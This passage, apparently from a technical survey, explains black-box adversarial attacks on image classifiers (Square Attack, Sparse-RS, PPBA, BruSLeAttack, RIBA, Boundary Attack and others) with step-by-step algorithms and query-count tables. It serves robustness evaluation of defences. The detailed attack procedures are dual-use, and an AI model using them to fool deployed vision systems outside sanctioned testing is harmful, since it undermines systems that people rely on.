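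For targeted attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced the margin with the cross-entropy loss, which depends on all the scores. They suspected the margin worked badly because the strongest competing class kept changing, so successive steps tended to cancel out.

### Why squares of a single colour work

A convolutional network applies small filters to every part of an image. A filter responds most strongly to a change that covers its whole window, so the changed region should contain as many complete windows as possible. For 3 × 3 filters, a 6 × 6 square contains 16 complete windows, while a 12 × 3 strip with the same area contains 10. Scattered pixels usually contain none. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for any given area, shapes as close as possible to a square contain the most complete windows.

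Like tiling, using a single colour takes advantage of the similarity between gradients at nearby pixels. Suppose the gradient is the same throughout a square of side $h$. If every pixel changes by the same amount, all $h^2$ contributions to the loss add up. If each pixel's change has its own random sign, most of the contributions cancel, and the total is typically about $h$ times a single pixel's contribution. For a 50 × 50 square, the total is about 50 times a single pixel's contribution with random signs, compared with 2,500 times with a single colour.

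It also leaves far fewer steps to choose from. A 50 × 50 square has 30,625 possible positions on a 224 × 224 image and eight possible colours, which gives 245,000 possible steps. Choosing the sign independently for each pixel and colour channel would allow $2^{7500}$ patterns at each position.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested these choices in 2020 on an ordinary ResNet-50, using 1,000 ImageNet images, an l∞ bound of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. The scattered versions changed as many pixels as the squares did. Every version succeeded on every image, so all the averages cover the same images.

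| Pixels changed | Random signs | Starting pattern | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | One per pixel and channel | Vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | One per pixel and channel | Vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Square | One for all channels | Vertical stripes | 129 | 18 |
| Rectangle | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
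| Square | One per channel | Random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per channel | Horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| Square | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

Grouping the pixels into squares cut the mean number of queries from 401 to 153, even with independent signs. Sharing a sign within each channel but leaving the pixels scattered cut it only to 339, probably because distant pixels often need opposite changes. Doing both cut it by 82%, to 73.

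The starting pattern had a smaller effect. Starting with stripes instead of a random pattern reduced the mean only from 91 to 73, but more than halved the median. Most of the gain therefore comes from the step distribution, while the stripes mainly help on images that are already easy to attack.

These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, since ten runs with different random seeds gave a mean of 72 queries with a standard deviation of 2. The initial size of the squares had little effect, and the mean stayed below 140 queries for starting areas between 1.25% and 40% of the image. The bound mattered much more, with the mean over successful attacks rising to 652 queries at 4/255, less than a third of 0.05.

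### What the convergence proof covers

Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove that a form of random search converges. Suppose that the gradient of the loss changes at a rate of at most $M$. A step δ then changes the loss by at most $\nabla L^\top\delta+M\|\delta\|_2^2/2$. If the steps average to zero, and the search always keeps the better of the old and new images, the expected decrease is at least

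$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,|\nabla L^\top\delta|-\tfrac{M}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2^2 .$$

The first term is the benefit of sometimes stepping downhill, and the second is the most that curvature can reduce that benefit. Halving the step halves the first term but quarters the second, so a short enough step makes progress on average whenever the gradient is nonzero. Over $T$ steps with lengths proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, the smallest expected gradient norm is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt T$. Halving this bound therefore takes four times as many steps.

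The proof requires the steps to have some average overlap with every possible gradient, and squares of a single colour do not. If the gradient alternates between +1 and −1 like a checkerboard, it sums to zero over every 2 × 2 square, so no such square can detect it. (The counterexample in the paper uses the pattern $(-1)^{kl}$ for row $k$ and column $l$, which actually sums to 2. The checkerboard, $(-1)^{k+l}$, works as intended.)

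The result instead covers the variant that draws an independent sign for every pixel and channel in the square, which needed 153 queries in the ablation, compared with 73 for the standard attack. It also assumes a smooth loss and no clipping, and the real attack cannot shorten its steps indefinitely because a square contains at least one pixel. A small gradient doesn't guarantee a misclassification. The proof gives some support to random search in general, but the evidence for the attack used in practice is experimental.

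### Testing for masked gradients

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether Square Attack can expose masked gradients. They attacked an MNIST classifier trained on adversarial examples with an l∞ bound, but they used an l2 bound, under which the classifier's gradients were already known to be unreliable for projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD follows the exact gradient and returns to the bound after each step. It can be restarted from several random points, and it counts as successful if any run succeeds. The black-box attacks could make up to 10,000 queries per image.

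The table shows robust accuracy, the share of images that the model still classified correctly under attack:

| Attack | ε = 2.0 | ε = 2.5 | ε = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 start | 79.6% | 69.2% | 57.6% |
| PGD, 100 restarts | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
| SimBA | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| Bandits | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| Square Attack | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

At ε = 2.5, testing only with PGD with 100 restarts would have put a model's robust accuracy at 36.0%, but a single run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%. SimBA, which like Square Attack does not estimate gradients, left it at 75.8%, so avoiding gradients is not enough and the choice of steps also matters.

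Square Attack had a similar effect on a defence that averages the classifier's outputs over random points around the image. On ImageNet, under an l∞ bound of 8/255, the defence's robust accuracy was 76.1% against PGD but 0.4% against Square Attack.

These results explain why Square Attack belongs to AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for testing defences. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) combined Square Attack with three attacks that use exact gradients. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size and use different losses, and the third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes an error. Square Attack is the only black-box member and runs once, with a limit of 5,000 queries.

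The four attacks are meant to fail for different reasons. Croce and Hein describe a CIFAR-10 model whose logits were so large that nearly every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was rounded to zero. Dividing the logits by a constant doesn't change the model's predictions, but it made PGD much more effective. This rescaling wouldn't affect random search on the logit margin, because it doesn't change which of two images has the lower margin.

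In 2020, AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but two of more than 50 models, and the drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. These results are for the whole ensemble, but Square Attack outperformed the ensemble's gradient-based attacks on all nine MNIST models tested. AutoAttack includes Square Attack to catch errors that the other three attacks miss, and low query counts matter mainly because they keep the test's computation manageable.

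### Other shapes of step

The same rule works with other limits on the perturbation, as long as the attacker can sample steps that satisfy them. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) limits the number of pixels that may change but not the size of each change. Gradient-based attacks work poorly under this limit because they cannot move gradually from one set of pixels to another.

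Sparse-RS starts with $k$ random pixels and sets each of their colour channels to 0 or 1. Each step restores some of these pixels to their original values and gives random colours to the same number of others. It swaps fewer pixels as the attack goes on, much as Square Attack shrinks its squares. With $k=150$, or 0.3% of the pixels in a 224 × 224 image, it fooled a VGG classifier on every image, with a mean of 171 queries and a median of 25.

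Sparse-RS raised the classifier's error rate to 98.2% by changing at most 50 pixels, compared with 87.0% for the stronger of two gradient-based attacks under the same limit. Croce and colleagues also used random search to place small patches and to colour thin frames around the image. All of these changes are visible, so the results don't measure robustness to small changes spread over the whole image.

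*Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025) keeps the l∞ bound but replaces squares with superpixels, which are connected regions of similar colour. The attack starts by adding ε to every value. It then goes through the superpixels in random order, one colour channel at a time, flips the sign of the perturbation inside each, and keeps the flip unless the loss gets worse. After trying every superpixel, it divides the image again into about four times as many superpixels. Finding the superpixels takes computation but no queries.

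Oe and colleagues compared this attack with four others, including Square Attack, on 19 ImageNet models and 5,000 images with ε = 4/255. Its success rate was on average 1.65 percentage points higher than that of the best competitor for each model after 100 iterations, and 2.10 points higher after 1,000. On one model, an ordinary ResNet-50, its success rate at 100 iterations was about 2.5 points lower than the best competitor's.

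The comparison changes the search procedure as well as the shape, so it can't show how much the superpixels contributed. A separate test on one ResNet-18 kept the procedure fixed and found that compact regions of even colour worked best, which supports using superpixels. The reported success rates include images the model misclassified before the attack. This inflates the rates but not the differences between attacks on the same images. The paper doesn't report average query counts, so it shows a gain only in success rate at a fixed query budget.

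*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) paints thin rotated rectangles over the image in random solid colours, typically 24 pixels long and one or two wide. The attack limits the area covered and works in two phases. In the first, it tries 25 proposals for each new stroke and keeps the best, even if that raises the loss, unlike the usual random-search rule. In the second, which starts once the strokes cover enough of the image, it removes one stroke at a time, tries 25 replacements, and accepts only improvements.

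In a rerun on ResNet-50 with the same hardware and a budget of 10,000 queries, STROKE succeeded on 98.4% of images at a nominal 2% of the area. Its capped mean was 796 queries, and it took 0.22 seconds per image. The patch version of Sparse-RS succeeded on 92.4% of images, with a capped mean of 1,557 queries and a time of 0.77 seconds per image.

The areas in this comparison were not strictly equal. STROKE switches to replacing strokes when the average area across a batch reaches 2%. Images that succeed after a few strokes keep this average down, which lets the attack cover more than 2% of the area in harder images. The higher success rate may partly reflect this extra area.

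The second phase raised the success rate from 64.0% to 84.6% at a nominal 1% of the area, and from 95.6% to 99.4% at 2%, but the version without this phase stopped after placing its strokes, so some of the gain may come from using more queries. The exact shape seems to matter less. On ResNet-50, circles and ellipses of similar area succeeded on 95.2% to 96.8% of images, compared with 99.4% for rectangles. On ViT-B/16, a transformer classifier, two of the ellipses did slightly better than rectangles and needed about 30% fewer queries.

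## Weighted sampling of steps from past successes

SimBA and Square Attack use the result of a trial only to accept or reject it. *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2020) introduced PPBA, a weighted-sampling attack that also uses past results to choose its next steps. PPBA restricts the search to a small set of patterns and learns, for each one, whether to add more of it, take some away or leave it unchanged.

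### The projection to about 1,500 dimensions

PPBA uses low-frequency cosine patterns, as SimBA's cosine version does. Let $A$ be a matrix with $m$ orthonormal rows, each holding one pattern. The attacker searches over a vector $z$ of $m$ amplitudes and converts it into a perturbation of the full image:

$$\delta=A^\top z .$$

Because the rows are orthonormal, $\|\delta\|_2=\|z\|_2$. The attacker can therefore enforce the l2 bound on the short vector $z$.

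Li and colleagues set $m$ to 1,500 for ResNet-50, 2,000 for VGG-16 and 4,000 for Inception-v3, compared with 150,528 numbers in a 224 × 224 image. They chose these values by attacking 100 separate images. On ResNet-50, every setting they tried between 500 and 3,000 gave a success rate of roughly 80% to 86%, so the choice was not critical. At about 750 queries per image, testing each setting took about 75,000 queries, which the published averages don't include.

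Li and colleagues also checked that the smaller space still contains adversarial examples. BIM, a gradient-based attack, succeeded on every image both with and without the restriction. On ResNet-50, the restriction reduced the average l2 norm from 4.03 to 2.06.

Shrinking the space does not help by itself. When Li and colleagues gave NES a random projection matrix instead, its capped mean on ResNet-50 hardly changed (1,511 queries against 1,521), and its success rate fell slightly. As explained earlier, a smaller space helps only if it holds more than its proportional share of the gradient, and a random space of $m$ dimensions holds on average exactly that share, $m/d$ of the gradient's squared length.

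### Three moves for each dimension

At every step, PPBA changes each amplitude $z_j$ by $-\rho$, 0 or $+\rho$, with $\rho=0.01$. For each dimension and each move $v$ it keeps two counts. The count $e_v$ records how often the loss fell when the dimension made that move, and $i_v$ records how often it did not. The effective rate of a move is

$$r_v=\frac{e_v}{e_v+i_v},$$

and the probability of drawing it next is its share of the three rates:

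$$P(\Delta z_j=v)=\frac{r_v}{r_{-\rho}+r_0+r_{+\rho}} .$$

The attack runs as follows.

1. Set $z$ to zero and every count to 1, so that all three moves start with a probability of one third.
2. Draw a move for each of the $m$ dimensions and add the moves to $z$. If the norm now exceeds the bound, scale the whole vector back.
3. Convert the vector into an image and query it.
4. Accept the new vector if the margin loss falls. Otherwise keep the old one.
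5. In every dimension, add 1 to the effective count of the move it made if the loss fell, or to the ineffective count if it did not.
6. Stop when the classifier errs or the budget runs out. Otherwise return to step 2.

Each pass uses one query. With equal probabilities and $m=1{,}500$, each step changes about 1,000 amplitudes and has an l2 norm of about 0.32. If accepted steps pointed in unrelated directions, the walk would reach a bound of 5 after about 250 of them. Weighting makes successive steps more alike, so the walk reaches the bound sooner. After that, the scaling in step 2 partly undoes earlier changes.

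For example, after ten queries, the step $+\rho$ in one dimension had worked in three of four trials, 0 in one of three, and $-\rho$ in none of three.

| Move | Effective count | Ineffective count | Effective rate | Next probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $+\rho$ | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| $-\rho$ | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

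The three rates add up to 1.27, and dividing each by this sum gives the last column. Starting the counts at 1 keeps every move's probability above zero, so the attack will still draw $-\rho$ about one time in six even though it has never worked.

Suppose the eleventh query draws $+\rho$ again and the loss rises. The rate of $+\rho$ falls to 4/7, and its probability to 0.49. The rejected step still provides information, because it makes the other two moves a little more likely even though this query didn't try them.

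### What one answer can teach 1,500 dimensions

Step 5 is the weak point. The classifier's reply shows only whether the combined change helped, but PPBA records that result as a success or failure for each of the 1,500 moves. In the example, it recorded a success for the zero move, which had contributed nothing.

A simple model shows how little the search learns about each dimension. Suppose that the loss is linear, that all 1,500 slopes have the same size, and that the moves are still equally likely. The combined effect of the other dimensions then has a standard deviation about 32 times the effect of one move. A move in the right direction therefore succeeds about 51.3% of the time, and a move in the wrong direction 48.7%. It takes about 1,600 trials of the right move just to reduce the standard error of its success rate to 1.3 percentage points, the difference from 50%. Those trials require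 about 4,700 queries, more than twice the 2,000 that Li and colleagues allowed.

The weights can still work, because small biases add up across many dimensions. With those success rates, PPBA would draw the right direction 34.2% of the time and the wrong one 32.5%. Over 1,500 dimensions, on average about 25 more amplitudes would move the right way than the wrong way. The standard deviation of that difference is about 32, so the share of steps that lower the loss would rise from 50% to about 79%. Errors in the individual counts matter little because they mostly cancel across dimensions. In effect, PPBA builds a rough gradient estimate from which steps were accepted or rejected, and carries it from step to step as Bandits does with its running guess.

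Real loss functions are curved, and the walk's position changes during the search. Li and colleagues measured the step-effective rate, the share of steps that lower the loss, on 50 images. It stayed above 20% throughout the search for PPBA and below 20% for Bandits with both priors. A floor of 20% is far below 79%, which suggests that much of the theoretical benefit disappears in at least part of the search. The comparison with Bandits also doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because the two attacks construct their steps differently, and Li and colleagues credit both the restricted moves and the weighting.

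Old counts probably cause some of the loss, because PPBA gives its first query the same weight as its latest. Suppose $+\rho$ worked in 60 of its first 100 trials, and the walk then reaches a region where it works only 40% of the time. It takes another 100 trials of $+\rho$, or nearly 300 queries, for the recorded rate to fall to 50%. Until then, the attack treats $+\rho$ as more likely to work than not. PPBA also learns each dimension separately, so it can't record that two changes work only in combination. Covariance adaptation in evolutionary search can record this.

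### How much the weights add

To test the weights, Li and colleagues ran the same walk with all three moves equally likely at every step, a version they called PRBA. The table gives capped means on 1,000 ImageNet images under an l2 bound of 5, with each failure counted as 2,000 queries.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,521 | 1,402 | 1,777 |
| NES with the projection | 1,125 | 1,117 | 1,493 |
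| PRBA (unweighted walk) | 790 | 663 | 1,118 |
| PPBA (weighted walk) | 668 | 548 | 1,051 |
| Bandits, time prior only | 1,306 | 1,169 | 1,615 |
| Bandits, time prior with the projection | 867 | 787 | 1,243 |
| Bandits, both priors | 970 | 871 | 1,274 |
| SimBA, cosine version | 779 | 722 | 1,181 |

On ResNet-50, PPBA uses 853 fewer queries than NES. The projection accounts for 396 of the queries saved (46%), the switch from gradient estimation to the random walk for 335 (39%), and the weights for 122 (14%). The weights also contribute the least on the other two models, with 13% of the savings on VGG-16 and 9% on Inception-v3. The walk contributes the most on those two models, with 53% and 52% respectively.

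These shares depend on the order of the changes. Adding the projection to NES saves 396 queries on ResNet-50, while adding it to Bandits with the time prior saves 439. Li and colleagues did not run the walk without the projection, so the table doesn't measure what the weights would add in the full space. The step from NES to the walk also changes several things at once, including the number of queries per update and whether the attack can reject an update. NES ran with its default settings, which were not chosen for a budget of 2,000, so a better-tuned NES might narrow the first two gaps.

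Comparing PRBA with PPBA gives the clearest measure of the effect of weighting, because the two methods differ only in their sampling probabilities. Weighting reduced the capped mean by 15% on ResNet-50, 17% on VGG-16 and 6% on Inception-v3. Success rates rose from 82.9% to 84.8%, from 88.5% to 90.3% and from 62.1% to 65.3%, respectively. With 1,000 images, each success rate has a standard error of between 1 and 1.5 percentage points, and the published tables don't report the spread over random seeds, so none of these increases is convincing by itself. The improvement in both measures on all three models is better evidence, and the area under the success curve also favours PPBA on each model.

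On Inception-v3, about two thirds of the 67 saved queries came from additional successes, each of which replaced a count of 2,000 with roughly 550. The rest came from slightly faster successes, which took a mean of 546 queries instead of 580. On ResNet-50, most of the saving came from faster successes, which took a mean of 430 queries instead of 540.

Without the weights, the walk was no better than SimBA on ResNet-50: its capped mean was 790 queries, against SimBA's 779. With the weights, PPBA used 14% fewer queries than SimBA on ResNet-50, 24% fewer on VGG-16 and 11% fewer on Inception-v3. SimBA still succeeded on more ResNet-50 images within the budget, 87.0% against PPBA's 84.8%.

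PPBA did better under an l∞ bound of 0.05, where it succeeded on 96.6% of images against ResNet-50 with a capped mean of 481 queries. SimBA succeeded on 88.4% with a capped mean of 797, and Bandits on 84.9% with 648. PPBA also worked against a commercial image classifier. Li and colleagues did not compare PPBA with Square Attack, so their results show that weighting improves this particular walk, but not whether a weighted walk beats a well-chosen fixed distribution.

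### Letting old results fade

Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021), in *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, adapt Square Attack with a memory that fades. Two small neural networks, called controllers, replace the fixed schedule for the size of the squares and the uniform choice among the eight colours. The position of each square remains random. The size controller receives the query number and a running success frequency,

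$$R_t=\gamma R_{t-1}+(1-\gamma)\frac{r_t}{0.25},$$

where $r_t$ is 1 if the latest square improved the loss and 0 if it didn't. Every further query multiplies the influence of an old result by γ. With $\gamma=0.9$, for example, its influence halves about every seven queries. The colour controller uses a separate frequency for each colour and updates it only when that colour comes up. It also gives every colour a minimum probability, so that none disappears from the search.

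During an attack, the frequencies adapt to the image and the target, but the rule that turns them into sizes and colours is learned beforehand on the attacker's own model, a ResNet-18 classifier for CIFAR-10 images. Yatsura and colleagues used this model's exact gradients to train both controllers for ten rounds on 1,000 images, with 1,000 queries per attack. This took about 10 million evaluations of the attacker's model and none of the target. The training objective counted only each square's immediate effect on the loss, because gradients traced back through a thousand random steps would have been too noisy to use.

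The trained controllers also worked on other models and datasets. Yatsura and colleagues used them to attack 16 robust CIFAR-10 models under an l∞ bound of 8/255 and compared the results with the better of two hand-made schedules, the original and AutoAttack's. The controllers lowered robust accuracy by a further 4.3 percentage points on average with 500 queries, 3.9 with 1,000, 1.6 with 2,500 and 0.4 with 5,000. With the largest budget, they did slightly worse on at least one model.

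A test on one of these models separates the two controllers. The figures are robust accuracy, so lower means a stronger attack.

| Square size | Colour | 500 queries | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original schedule | Uniform | 80.6% | 76.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Original schedule | Learned | 81.0% | 76.4% | 69.9% | 67.2% |
| Learned | Uniform | 76.9% | 73.7% | 69.8% | 67.6% |
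| Learned | Learned | 76.9% | 73.4% | 69.0% | 67.2% |

Of the two, the colour controller is closer to PPBA's weighting, since it can make recently successful colours more likely. It never gained more than 0.9 points and did slightly worse than uniform colours with 500 queries and the original schedule. On another model it mildly favoured black and white, drawing each about 18% of the time, compared with 12.5% under uniform sampling.

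The size controller provided almost all of the improvement at small budgets. It keeps the squares large for longer when many proposals succeed and shrinks them sooner when few do. Some of its advantage may come from a better average schedule, which an attacker could fix in advance, rather than from responding to recent successes. This comparison cannot separate the two effects.

The learned version improved targeted attacks more. On an undefended ResNet-50 for ImageNet, with an l∞ bound of 0.05 and 2,500 queries, 62.5% of images were classified correctly at the start and not moved to the target class by the original Square Attack. The learned version reduced this to 27.8%. For untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 with the same budget, the learned version was slightly worse, leaving 2.6% instead of 2.3%.

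### Weighting pixels in sparse attacks

When an attack changes only a few pixels, fewer choices could explain each of the model's replies. *BruSLeAttack* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2024) uses this to learn which changed pixels are worth keeping. It starts by drawing a synthetic image in which every colour channel of every pixel is either 0 or 1. Whenever it changes a pixel, it copies the colour at that position from the synthetic image. The search therefore chooses only positions, whereas Sparse-RS, the random search by Croce and colleagues, also chooses among eight extreme colours for each pixel.

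The attack looks for the best set of $B$ pixels to replace:

1. Query several random sets of $B$ pixels and keep the one with the lowest loss.
2. Draw the pixels to retain from the current set, favouring those with large weights.
3. Fill the free places with new pixels. Their probabilities depend on their weights and on how much the synthetic colour differs from the original.
4. Query the new set and accept it if the loss falls.
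5. Update the weights and return to step 2, replacing fewer pixels as the attack goes on.

The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about a set of probabilities that add up to 1. For each pixel it has a parameter $\alpha_i$, and the pixel's expected probability is $\alpha_i/\sum_k\alpha_k$. The attack updates this parameter from two counts, one of how often the pixel was in use and one of how often the loss failed to fall after its removal. A pixel that proved costly to remove should then be more likely to stay. (The text of the paper describes the second count this way, but its equation counts pixels that the attack has just added. An implementer should check which version the code uses.)

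All of this evidence comes from queries about the image under attack, and nothing carries over to the next image. Vo and colleagues tested targeted attacks on ResNet-50 with 200 ImageNet images and five target classes for each. They also gave Sparse-RS the synthetic colours without the weights. These are success rates after 4,000 queries:

| Pixels changed (approx.) | Sparse-RS | Sparse-RS with synthetic colours | BruSLeAttack |
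|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 49.9% | 49.2% | 57.3% |
| 300 | 59.6% | 58.7% | 75.1% |
| 400 | 65.8% | 62.9% | 84.3% |
| 500 | 69.3% | 67.3% | 88.6% |

Choosing from fewer colours did not help Sparse-RS. With 500 pixels, Sparse-RS needed about 8,000 queries to reach the success rate that BruSLeAttack had at 4,000. By 10,000 queries the gap had narrowed, with success rates of 97.7% for BruSLeAttack and 94.3% for Sparse-RS.

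Vo and colleagues attribute the advantage to learning from past changes. The table only partly supports this, because BruSLeAttack also favours pixels with a large colour difference and has its own schedule for replacing pixels. Vo and colleagues found that ignoring colour difference when sampling new pixels worked badly when the attack could change few pixels. The weights therefore account for at most the 19-percentage-point gap at 500 pixels, unless the other two features made the attack worse.

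The gains were much smaller in untargeted attacks, where success is easier. With 100 pixels and 1,000 queries against ResNet-50, BruSLeAttack succeeded on 92.2% of images and Sparse-RS on 88.6%. Against a vision transformer, the rates were 73.0% and 71.2%.

The gap between Sparse-RS and BruSLeAttack depended on the defence. With at most 0.2% of pixels changed and 5,000 queries, an ImageNet model trained on l∞ adversarial examples kept 12.2% accuracy against Sparse-RS and 11.8% against BruSLeAttack. With a defence that adds random noise, accuracy was 56.8% against Sparse-RS and 42.6% against BruSLeAttack, possibly because a single noisy reply can mislead plain random search, while weights based on many replies average out some of the noise. In July 2026, *Random Logit Scaling* used BruSLeAttack as a benchmark, treating it as the strongest sparse score-based attack, and tested defences against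 it with 10 or 30 changed pixels on CIFAR-10 and 100 or 300 on ImageNet.

### Learning from the size of the change

PPBA and BruSLeAttack use only whether each proposal lowered the loss, so a proposal that nearly fools the classifier gets the same credit as one that barely helps. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, September 2026) describes RIBA, an attack that also uses how much the loss changed.

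RIBA learns a Gaussian distribution over whole perturbations, with a separate mean and standard deviation for each number in the perturbation. It draws a vector $u$ from this distribution and queries $x+\varepsilon\tanh(u)$, clipped to valid pixel values. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the result always satisfies the l∞ bound. The score that it tries to increase is

$$\max_{k\ne y}\log f_k-\log f_y ,$$

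which is a margin on a logarithmic scale with its sign reversed. It becomes positive once the classifier errs.

A second model, the critic, learns to predict this score from the perturbation. It is a neural network with one hidden layer of six units. After every query, RIBA stores the perturbation and its score with past results, then updates the critic 40 times and the Gaussian 120 times. The attack can compute the critic's gradients exactly, so these updates need no further queries. The critic is a small surrogate model, trained from scratch for each image on the target's outputs. An additional term in the objective rewards randomness, which keeps the Gaussian from narrowing too early.

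RIBA draws each query afresh from the current distribution. It doesn't keep a best image and modify it, so it isn't a random walk in the sense used so far. Krone and colleagues compared it with Square Attack under a limit of 10,000 queries, and their means and medians cover only successful attacks.

| Target | Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
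| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Square Attack | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | RIBA | 100% | 311 | 79 |

RIBA's clearest advantage is on the ResNet-18 for which Krone and colleagues had tuned its settings. On ImageNet, where they reused nearly all of those settings, its mean query count was higher on both models. On the transformer, its median was 23% lower, but a minority of images took so many queries that its mean was 52% higher.

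Krone and colleagues report the opposite pattern on Inception-v3, where Square Attack succeeded quickly on easy images and RIBA did better on hard ones. Among the hardest 5%, RIBA averaged 2,069 queries and Square Attack 2,779. They suggest that Square Attack's stripes suit convolutional networks and help less against transformers. But RIBA failed on eight of the 1,000 Inception-v3 images, and Square Attack on four. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries gives a capped mean of about 317 for RIBA and 260 for Square Attack, so RIBA's advantage on hard images doesn't make up for its slower start and extra failures.

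The scale of the score strongly affects an attack that learns from it. In a test on 200 CIFAR-10 images, removing the logarithm raised RIBA's mean from 107 queries to 579. RIBA was also sensitive to the reward for randomness, and a standard setting from reinforcement learning raised the mean to 306. Cutting the Gaussian's updates from 120 per query to 20 added only 13 queries, so an attacker short of computing power could skip most of the updates.

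Because each draw is independent of the last one, RIBA can also send several perturbations at once and update its sampling distribution from all the replies together. Batches of eight cut the number of calls to the target from 107 to 24, but those 24 calls contain about 192 queries. With batches of 64, the attack needed 13 calls and about 830 queries. Larger batches reduce waiting time but use more queries, because the whole batch is drawn before any of its results can update the distribution.

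## Random walks along the decision boundary

Decision-based attacks use only the classifier's predicted label. If they searched randomly from the original image, they couldn't tell which changes helped until one happened to cause an error. They therefore start from a misclassified image and move it towards the original, using the label to check whether each closer image still fools the classifier. An untargeted attack can start from random noise, and a targeted attack can start from any image that the classifier assigns to the target class.

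### The Boundary Attack

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, a random walk that stays close to the boundary between right and wrong labels. Let $D$ be the l2 distance from the current image to the original image $x$. Each attempt runs as follows.

1. Draw a random direction, scale it to length $\delta D$, and add it to the current image.
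2. Move the result back to distance $D$ from $x$, which makes the step purely sideways.
3. Query the image. If the classifier gets it right, discard the step and start again.
4. Otherwise move the image a fraction κ of the way towards $x$ and query it again.
5. Keep the new image if the classifier still errs. Otherwise return to the old one.

In this invented example, an "image" is two numbers with no limits on their values. The original is (0, 0), and the classifier errs whenever the first number is at least 3.5, so the nearest misclassified image is (3.5, 0). The walk starts at (4, 3), a distance of 5 from the original, with δ = 0.2 and κ = 0.1.

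| Query | Move | Point | Distance | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sideways | (4.51, 2.16) | 5.00 | Wrong | Continue |
| 2 | Inwards | (4.06, 1.94) | 4.50 | Wrong | Keep |
| 3 | Sideways | (3.60, 2.70) | 4.50 | Wrong | Continue |
| 4 | Inwards | (3.24, 2.43) | 4.05 | Right | Return to (4.06, 1.94) |

The first sideways move led deeper into the region of errors, which left room to move inwards. The second led back towards the boundary, so the inward move crossed it. A plane has only two sideways directions, so a random choice is good half the time. In an image with 150,528 numbers, nearly every sideways step is almost perpendicular to the direction that leads deeper, so it gains very little room and the inward steps must be tiny.

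The attack adjusts both step sizes as it goes. If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a step, about half of the sideways steps from a point close to it should stay on the wrong side. A much lower share suggests that the boundary curves within the step, and the attack reduces δ. If the share is close to half or higher, it increases δ. It adjusts κ in the same way from the results of the inward moves, and the search has converged when κ approaches zero. The attack uses past results to set the length of its steps, but not their direction. Brendel and colleagues suggested that a future version could learn the directions from recent successes.

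On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack needed an average of 1.2 million queries per image to converge, measured on 20 images. Carlini and Wagner's strong gradient-based attack used 16,000 predictions and as many gradients. The Boundary Attack's median squared change was $1.0\times10^{-7}$ per input value, compared with $2.2\times10^{-7}$ for Carlini and Wagner's. For a 224 × 224 image, the Boundary Attack's figure corresponds to an l2 distance of about 0.12, far below the bounds of 4 or 5 common in score-based tests. An attacker who only needs to get within such a bound can stop much earlier.

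Gradient masking doesn't affect the walk unless it also changes the labels. Brendel and colleagues tested defensive distillation, a training method that hides gradients by pushing the output probabilities towards 0 and 1. A simple gradient-based attack failed completely, but the Boundary Attack still found adversarial examples close to the original images. On CIFAR-10, though, the median squared size of its perturbations more than doubled, so they were about 1.5 times as long as on the undefended model.

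### Biasing the random steps

The original attack draws its sideways steps evenly from all directions. Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, treat it as a sampling method whose distribution an attacker can tilt towards promising directions. They propose three ways to do so:

- **Image frequency.** Replace the independent noise on each pixel with Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern from computer graphics.
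- **Regional mask.** Multiply the step at each pixel by $|x_{\text{adv}}-x|$, the current difference from the original, and rescale the step to its old length. Regions that already match the original then change little.
- **Surrogate gradient.** Take a surrogate model's gradient, remove the part that points along the line to the original, and mix the rest into the random step: $(1-w)\,\eta+w\,\eta_{\text{s}}$. Here $\eta$ is the random step and $\eta_{\text{s}}$ the surrogate's direction, both of length 1. A weight $w$ of at most 0.5 generally worked well.

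Brunner and colleagues tested every combination in targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with 1,000 ImageNet images. They counted an attack as successful once its l2 distance fell below 25.89.

| Biases in use | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 17% | 25% | 33% |
| Frequency | 8% | 31% | 47% | 57% |
| Mask | 4% | 22% | 35% | 44% |
| Surrogate | 6% | 19% | 29% | 38% |
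| Frequency and mask | 9% | 46% | 72% | 80% |
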